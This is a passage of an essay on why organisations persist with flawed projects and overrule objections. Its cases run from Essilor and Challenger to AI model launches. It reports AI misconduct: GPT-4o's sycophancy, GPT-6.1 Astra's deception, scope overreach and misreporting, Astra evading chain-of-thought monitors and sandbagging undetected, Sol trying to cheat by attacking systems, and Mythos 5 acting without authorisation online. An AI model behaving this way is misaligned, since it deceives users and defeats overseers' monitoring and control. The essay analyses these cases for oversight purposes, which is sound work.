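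In an earlier survey of more senior people, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2022, Hubert Trübel and Mark Seidler asked decision-makers across the pharmaceutical industry which biases mattered and what might counter them. *Mitigating Biases in Pharmaceutical R&D Decision-Making*, a summary by Seidler's firm, Strategic Decisions Group, reports their conclusion that top leaders are responsible for rigorous efforts to reduce bias and that the industry needs more tools for doing so. Making leaders responsible is sensible, but a leader who champions a project would then have to guard against their own bias. Trübel also worked on the 2023 survey, so the two surveys are not fully independent evidence.

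### Why a manager may keep bad news quiet

Bad projects can survive even when nobody misjudges them. *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* (Simester and Zhang, 2010) models a company whose managers should know that demand for a product will be low but continue it because of how the company pays them. A bonus for success encourages a manager to continue a product with poor prospects, since ending it removes any chance of the bonus. The company could also pay managers for ending weak products, but that would reduce their incentive to pursue success.

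A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. A manager first decides whether to work hard on developing a product, which the manager would dislike as much as losing $40,000. The manager then privately learns whether demand is high or low; the two are equally likely. If the manager has worked hard, the product has a 60% chance of success when demand is high and a 20% chance when it is low. Without that work, it always fails.

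The manager's average chance of success is 40%, so a $100,000 bonus for success is just enough to make the work worthwhile. If demand is low, the chance falls to 20%, but continuing is still worth $20,000 to the manager, while stopping is worth nothing. The manager therefore keeps quiet about the low demand and continues.

Now the company offers $20,000 for ending a low-demand product. A manager who works hard receives $40,000 on average, which only covers the effort, while a manager who does no work can report low demand, end the product and collect $20,000. To make hard work worthwhile again, the company has to raise the success bonus to $200,000 and the payment for stopping to $40,000, which doubles its average pay bill from $40,000 to $80,000. If the extra pay is more than the company would lose on low-demand products, it does better to let some of them continue.

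Simester and Zhang therefore conclude that the company must either pay an even larger bonus for success or accept some investment in products that few people want. If the company could check demand itself, it would not need to pay the manager to be honest about it.

The result also depends on how much effort the manager must make to continue. In the example, the hard work is over by the time the bad news arrives, so continuing takes no effort. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) analyses people who must keep working and may privately discover bad news. In one of its cases, a simple contract is enough to make them stop when they do. The company sets each period's bonus just high enough to make the effort worthwhile for someone who has found no bad news. Anyone who has found bad news then expects to earn too little to justify the effort, and stops without any special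 reward.

A champion at a large company probably resembles the manager in the first model more closely, because the champion draws a salary whether or not the project is sound and keeps the status it brings for as long as it continues. For a frontier model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, though, the expense of rewarding people who honestly report bad news looks small compared with the money a mistaken approval could waste. If AI companies don't offer such rewards, the expense is unlikely to be the main reason.

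### When the whole company believes

Royer spent two years studying failed products at two large French companies through documents and interviews. She concluded that most people involved sincerely believed in the products, rather than hiding what they knew. She calls this collective belief. It starts with a champion, who often acts on a hunch, and spreads to people who want the same result for their own reasons. At Essilor, some hoped the new lens would eliminate competitors, and others hoped it would protect jobs in the glass-lens factories. Eventually, people who have never met the champion share the belief.

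Essilor's lens combined glass and plastic. In 1979 a researcher claimed to be able to make it, the head of research took a personal interest, and a trial lens was ready two days later. The company did no initial market research but forecast sales of about 40 million lenses a year by 1985. In September 1980 its glass supplier reported trouble with an American breakage test, which cut the forecast to 10 million. Further tests showed that the lens tended to break when opticians fitted it into a frame, and production cost twice as much as predicted. Essilor launched it anyway in June 1982, expecting to sell 200,000 by the end of the year, and sold 20,000.

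Essilor then released a second version and a third. Managers had told researchers to solve the fitting problem before the company committed to the third. The researchers did not solve it, but the head of research argued that the layers no longer separated, and the launch went ahead in 1987. Essilor did not define how much scratching the lens should withstand until 1990, the year it decided to give up. The project had cost 300 million francs, more than $50 million at the time.

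Lafarge, a building-materials company, was developing a gypsum crystal for use in making paper. In late 1988 senior managers came close to setting a proper stop criterion when they agreed to fund a factory only if the team first verified the manufacturing process, the product's quality and that customers would accept it. A more concentrated version then failed a trial at Lafarge's partner, a paper manufacturer, which began putting off further trials. Senior managers still released the money after a presentation by the project's members. The factory opened in September 1990 with nothing ready to produce. Lafarge ended the project in early 1992, after spending 150 million francs, nearly $30 million.

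Lafarge's executives later admitted that they had not followed their own criteria, which were vague enough to be easy to meet. The written criteria did not help when people who believed in the project also judged whether the team had met them.

The Essilor and Lafarge projects both ended after a champion left for unrelated reasons and a respected insider took over the job. This fits Guenzel's evidence that past spending has less influence after a change of chief executive. Royer calls these successors exit champions. They argue the opposite case, but they also collect hard evidence about whether the project can work and then act on it. Neither succeeded at the first attempt, and colleagues questioned their motives. Earlier doubters had failed entirely. People at Essilor dismissed one as a habitual sceptic, and people at Lafarge reminded another that he lacked industrial experience.

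However, Royer chose failures, so her cases cannot show how often collective belief leads a company astray. Essilor's own Varilux lens, which corrects near and distance vision without a visible dividing line, is a counterexample. It also began without market research and sold slowly at first, but it became a great success. The managers who cited Varilux in defence of the new lens were using real evidence badly, because although a product can succeed after a slow start, most products that sell slowly at first probably continue to do so.

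### GPT-4o and the launch date

In 2024 OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, before its safety tests were complete. The Washington Post reported that the company had also invited staff to a launch party before testing began. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. Testers compressed the work into one week despite complaints from employees, and three people said members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry.

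OpenAI told the newspaper that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said that the timing had been squeezed but that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time with the results.

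In April the team also agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good arrangement because a bad result would not force anyone to cancel the launch, so reporting one would have done the company much less harm. But the fallback protected the public only against problems that testers could find and the advisory group could recognise in the time available.

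OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* later reported low risk in three of the four categories and borderline medium risk in the fourth, persuasion. Many employees had expected the model to pass, and a longer test might have given the same scores. The case is therefore evidence that the process was weak, but not that it led to a wrong decision. None of the people quoted explains who argued for the May date, or whether fear of a rival influenced the choice more than attachment to the product did. But the party planned before the tests suggests that staff already considered the launch settled, much as an Essilor manager recalled that the only question about the lens was when to launch it.

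OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Less than a year later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing, according to the timeline in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

### The flattering update of April 2025

That same month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday, and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day.

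OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision in unusual detail. Engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model during training for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but by OpenAI's account none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it soon afterwards called "the wrong call".

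The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on that measure because of the flattery, so a good score could not rule it out.

Journalists' accounts suggest that the warnings were clearer than OpenAI's version implies. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that in March the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders were already getting puzzling emails from people describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for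 ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model but was overruled when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back.

Past success may also have made the method harder to question, in what looks like champion bias toward a technique instead of a person. According to Wall Street Journal passages that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the original GPT-4o won over users after heavy training on their preferences, though early versions had shown little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept relying on those preferences in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

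Inadequate testing is another possible explanation. Jack Scannell, whose research Shaywitz discusses alongside Grainger's, blames many failures in drug development on tests that poorly predict what will happen in patients. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test was a failure of that kind, and an impartial committee could have made the same mistake with the same data. Outsiders cannot tell how much a champion mattered because neither OpenAI nor these reports reveal who made the final decision, how many testers were uneasy or how strongly they objected.

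OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Most importantly, it committed to treating problems such as deception as a reason to block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and when the A/B test looked good. Its checks for such problems had previously mostly tracked progress and had not directly blocked launches. OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who decides whether their objections are serious enough, so a future manager could still approve a launch with good user numbers and a few uneasy testers.

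## How rank and fear keep objections from changing decisions

Before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, some of its testers said the model felt slightly off. Many objections are never voiced. Managers may also soften a warning as they pass it up, until the person deciding hears only a mild reservation. That person may also hear the full warning and overrule it without giving a reason. Overruling an objection for a stated reason is ordinary management, since someone has to decide when colleagues disagree.

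Concerns can be lost at several stages, and the losses multiply. If employees voice half of their serious concerns, half of those reach the decision-maker at full strength, and the decision-maker acts on half of those, then one concern in eight changes a decision. An anonymous hotline that got employees to voice every serious concern would raise that to one in four if nothing else improved.

### Why employees say nothing

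Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study in the *Journal of Management Studies*, and 85% recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, given by 30%, was fear of being seen in a bad light, for example as a complainer. A quarter thought speaking up would achieve nothing, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The sample was small, and the employees were explaining their own motives. Still, if the ranking of reasons is roughly right, much of the silence would continue even with whistleblower protection, because the law can't prevent colleagues from thinking badly of someone who objects.

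People can also stay silent because others do. In a 2005 study, James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors of American companies and found that directors tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared their doubts about the company's strategy. Directors who thought they were alone raised their doubts less often, and their companies were more likely to persist with a poorly performing strategy.

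A meeting where nobody objects is weak evidence that a project is sound. Suppose 30% of the projects that reach a review have a serious flaw, that five engineers know about each flaw, and that each engineer has a 20% chance of mentioning it, whatever the others do. When there is a flaw, all five will stay silent about a third of the time, so their silence should lower the estimated chance of a flaw only from 30% to 12%. If instead they all speak only when one respected colleague does, the estimate should fall only to 26%.

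### Deference to rank

In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a caller posing as a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses who didn't know him and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The label set the maximum daily dose at 10 milligrams, and hospital rules forbade telephone orders. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the drug (a harmless substitute) before a researcher stopped them. In a similar 1977 experiment by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson, the nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 complied. A superior's rank seems to matter most when the junior person is alone and unsure of the facts, so AI companies may reduce its influence by letting testers discuss their findings with each other.

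A leader can narrow a discussion without giving orders. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers gave 40 four-person teams a problem to solve. Some leaders were trained to state their own solution at the start, and others to hold back and invite every view. Teams whose leaders held back proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. The participants were students with nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be among executives.

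Ambition can distort what subordinates tell their managers. In a 1962 study of 52 pairs of industrial managers, William Read compared what each boss and subordinate saw as the subordinate's most troublesome problems. The more the subordinate wanted promotion, the less the boss tended to know about those problems.

Hierarchy has advantages too. Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky examined 5,104 Himalayan expeditions with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. Expeditions from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died. Neither pattern appeared among solo climbers, so both probably came from how the groups worked together. The researchers suggest that a clear chain of command helps a group coordinate but discourages its junior members from reporting danger. Other differences between countries could also explain the results,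 and the researchers could not observe what climbers said during the expeditions.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The best-documented case of an overruled objection is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, took testimony from most of the people involved in the decision and published it.

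Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, made the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so a joint might not seal in time. On the evening of 27 January, with a freezing night forecast at the Florida launch site, Thiokol's engineers explained this by telephone to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

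Marshall's managers pushed back hard. George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and asked, "When do you want me to launch, next April?" He also argued that the engineers' charts did not clearly show that cold was to blame, because gas had leaked past the O-rings on a warm flight as well as on the coldest one. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued most strongly for delay, admitted he could not quantify the danger.

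Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again until they saw that the managers had stopped listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they needed to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and the launch could proceed, and Marshall asked for the recommendation in writing.

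Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, whereas a contractor normally had to prove that it was safe. The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions under those two rules. Suppose one rule forbids a launch unless the chance of disaster is shown to be under 1%, and the other allows it unless that chance is shown to be over 95%. If the evidence points to 10%, the first rule stops the launch and the second lets it go ahead. A better rule would weigh the harm of a disaster against the harm of a delay. If losing the shuttle is a thousand times as bad as waiting for warmer weather, waiting is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points.

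The engineers also had better evidence than they showed. Their charts focused on flights with damaged O-rings. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. Nobody had made that comparison for the meeting, though it might have given Lund a firmer answer to Mulloy.

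The warning never reached the NASA officials with the final say on the launch. They did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He thought managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep their funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

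The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), thought this made the managers sound too calculating. In Vaughan's account, they followed NASA's rules, and after years of flights that came back with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers had come to treat the damage as acceptable. Both explanations may be right, since people used to a risk will demand more proof from anyone who objects to it.

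Launch controllers had a stronger position than Thiokol's engineers Boisjoly and Thompson, who had to persuade their own employer and its largest customer. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that every station answers in turn before a rocket launches, and any one of them can hold it with a "no-go" without having to persuade anyone.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in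 dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific acts (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

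Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking information for a September news article about Astra.

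Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule about documents while doing work the company asked for, especially if the rule is new. OpenAI may also have reasons to withhold details, such as the privacy of other employees. But even if OpenAI was right about every violation, staff who don't know which act led to their colleagues losing their jobs may avoid any kind of contact that might have been the reason, including contact OpenAI wants them to have with evaluators.

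Korbak and colleagues, who are not neutral witnesses, say former colleagues have already become afraid to speak. No survey has measured whether OpenAI's staff raise fewer concerns than they did in September. Korbak and colleagues also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for pacing the frontier, so open disagreement had been common enough before. Their most practical request is for OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals.

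### Doubts about the strongest internal models

In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were far more capable than the public ones and that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge feared executives would choose profit over safety.

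OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It also pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but that number cannot show what share of the staff agrees, and "many" could mean a vocal minority. It is also unclear from the article whether the employees told executives everything and lost the argument, or told a reporter what they would not tell their managers. If they lost the argument, better channels for raising concerns would not help them.

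Some staff do speak under their own names. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two Anthropic employees who did so in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models, resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests alignment methods, stayed, and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger posted that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and quoted an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Staff can more easily voice a fear their boss has already published than tell the boss that a particular model should not be released.

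### Equity and dependence on a few leaders

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which can make objecting expensive. If an employee would lose $3 million in shares if dismissed, and thinks an objection carries a 5% risk of dismissal, objecting costs them $150,000 on average. If the objection has a 1% chance of changing the decision, then by this calculation the employee should speak only if a better decision is worth at least $15 million to them personally. With a 10% chance, the figure drops to $1.5 million. A company that wants more candour can lower the risk of speaking or act on more of what it hears, and the two reinforce each other.

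In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names.

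Owning shares doesn't always discourage dissent. Someone who has sold enough of them can afford to resign, and a disaster would hurt shareholders too. Safety researchers can also find work elsewhere. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. But researchers can study the strongest models at only a few companies, and anyone who wants to influence those models has to stay on good terms with one of them.

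Employees' finances can depend heavily on one leader. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and he was back within days. At the time, employees were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Many surely had other reasons to want Altman back, but an employee who agreed with the board would have had to oppose nearly every colleague and perhaps lose a lot of money.

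Reporting lines also affect whether objections change decisions. OpenAI's safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. A leader in charge of both research and safety can change a training plan without persuading another department. But that leader also has research targets to meet, and must judge how much of a safety team's warning to pass on to an executive who wants those targets met.

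### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

Objections sometimes succeed, even against a chief executive. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. After criticism, he wrote that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI planned the feature for December, postponed it twice, and in March 2026 put it on hold indefinitely.

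OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan for "Adult Mode", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, and one member warned of creating a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees doubted that the work fitted OpenAI's mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that investors may have been decisive, because they questioned risking the company's reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

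The feature also worked badly. Training on sexual material led the models to produce illegal scenarios that engineers struggled to filter out. The system for estimating users' ages misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder. With 100 million under-age users a week, that error rate could give 12 million of them access.

OpenAI had already fired one prominent opponent of "adult mode", vice president of product policy Ryan Beiermeister, in January. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she denies, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. TechSpot adds that, by the reported account, her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders cannot settle that dispute, but other employees, unlike investors, may have worried that opposing the feature could get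 them fired.

OpenAI might have dropped adult mode without any of these objections. It cancelled its video generator, Sora, in the same week and wanted to concentrate on its core products, according to Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026). Under the continuation rule, success was worth little, the remaining cost was rising, and the engineers were more useful on other work. The objectors helped by pointing some of this out. A frontier model whose revenue investors expect to pay for years of computing would be much harder to stop, because the people with the most power to object would be among those who wanted it released.

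### What the public cases leave out

All these cases became public because something went wrong or people fell out. Newspapers don't report it when a tester raises a problem and the team quickly fixes it, nor can they report objections that nobody voiced. Because both are missing from the record, public cases can show how objections fail but not how often.

An overruled objection also doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions to proceed, of which 50 are mistakes. Staff object to 80% of the mistakes and 10% of the sound decisions, which makes 40 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones. A manager who overruled all 135 would be right about 70% of the time, and could truthfully say that most warnings turn out to be wrong.

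Whether that manager is doing a good job depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false go and a false stop are equally bad, overruling everyone does 40 units of harm and giving in to everyone does 95, so the manager is right to be stubborn. If a false go is ten times as bad, overruling does 400 units of harm and giving in still does 95. The first case may fit a delayed software feature, and the second fits a model that nobody can reliably contain. In both cases, the manager would have the same good record of predicting which warnings will come to nothing.

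## Model releases and training runs that companies delayed or cancelled in 2026

Some warnings change companies' decisions. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one frontier model over its hacking ability and cancelled another after it behaved deceptively in tests. Anthropic kept a model from the public for about two months and later postponed training its next one. How much can be learned about the companies from these decisions depends on what the companies gave up. A company needs little resolve to stop if a replacement is nearly ready, it still has products to sell and it can use its computers for other work.

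| Model | What stopped | What continued | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August) | The release, and internal work below a new security standard | Training and tests that met the standard | 27 days from public warning to launch | New safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September) | The release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and research on the same base model | Permanently | Nothing, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
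| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April) | General release | Use by selected organisations and inside Anthropic | About two months | Claude Fable 5, a similar model with more safeguards |
| Anthropic's next model (November) | The main training run | Other research and all existing products | At least six weeks | Planned start in January |

### GPT-6 Astra

In early August, OpenAI's tests of its Astra model showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, the highest in its framework, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI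 paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The announcement names no decision-maker, but OpenAI's framework gives the chief executive the final say.

OpenAI paused work because it could not show that Astra was safely below the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed, whereas before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to show that flying was unsafe. OpenAI confirmed only on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. If it had waited for that confirmation, the work would have continued for more than three weeks without the new protections.

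An OpenAI spokesperson said that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face incident and partly because of extra safety work (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). The 27 days between the warning and the launch do not measure the delay, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time anyway and had already lost time to the incident. Without the original launch date, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came from the Critical finding.

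OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers more strictly, extend automatic monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, and train the model to refuse more harmful requests. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models had very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. At launch, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

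OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch on 3 September, also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes complete sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had asked for such behaviour, and that Astra generally broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol.

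That defence is reasonable, but the weakness also makes the evidence for it less convincing. A model that can hide its reasoning might behave well only when it suspects it is being tested, so Astra's perfect score on the cheating test is less reassuring than the same score from a model whose reasoning is easier to read. OpenAI launched Astra with monitoring as one of its main safeguards, though it acknowledged that Astra had made monitoring less dependable.

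The delay was still expensive. Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI was counting on sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, Forlini reports, yet it restricted the features those customers would want most. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI always intended to release Astra, so its staff only had to accept a later launch, which is much easier for a model's advocates to accept than a cancellation.

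### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

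After a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception as a reason to block a launch, even when other results looked good. The cancellation is the clearest public sign that it meant this. In 2025, testers had only an uneasy feeling to weigh against good user numbers. For the cancelled model, OpenAI had evaluations that measured the problem directly and an earlier model to compare it with, so anyone advocating its release would have found the result harder to dismiss.

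OpenAI still had other new models to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. In *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, Davis (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also planned to keep using GPT-6.1's base model, the raw model produced by the main training run, for further research. The base model is usually the most expensive part to replace, so OpenAI would have written off only the later training, which it could try again.

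OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers who would have had GPT-6.1 in October waited perhaps a month or two longer for a model better than GPT-6.

A company has less to gain from releasing a risky model when its successor is close. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $50 million a week until its successor replaced it, but releasing it would cost the company an expected $500 million in lawsuits and lost trust. If the successor is six weeks away, the release earns $300 million and the company should cancel it. If the successor is a year away, the release earns $2.6 billion and the company would go ahead, even though the model is just as dangerous. OpenAI's real figures are unknown, but its decision in September is weak evidence of what it would do if a replacement were a year away.

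GPT-6.1's faults would also have annoyed customers. OpenAI had expected the model to be especially good at working without human help, and people are unlikely to trust such a model if it exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done. OpenAI therefore had both safety and commercial reasons not to release it. Those reasons would conflict for a model that served its users perfectly but helped a few of them attack other people.

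### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release to everyone. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a product leader at Anthropic, called the release "deliberately more conservative". The restriction lasted about two months and ended when Anthropic had safeguards it considered good enough, much as OpenAI's delay of Astra did. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model during that time, though it could still sell its older ones. Withholding a model for being too powerful also advertises its power, so publicity may have offset some of the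 lost sales.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour alignment review that Mythos Preview had to pass before more staff could use it as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The review could not have tested many tasks that take an agent hours or days to complete.

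A later failure had a similar cause. In July, Claude Mythos 5, the version that selected partners use without Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release audits found no sign of misalignment that severe. The model could pass without anyone overruling an objection or defending past spending. The company has added tests for this behaviour but says the most concerning behaviour remains difficult to find before release.

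In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). The stop lasted nearly as long as the time between OpenAI's warning about Astra and its launch, but it is evidence about the government's willingness to stop a model rather than Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's delay of its next model

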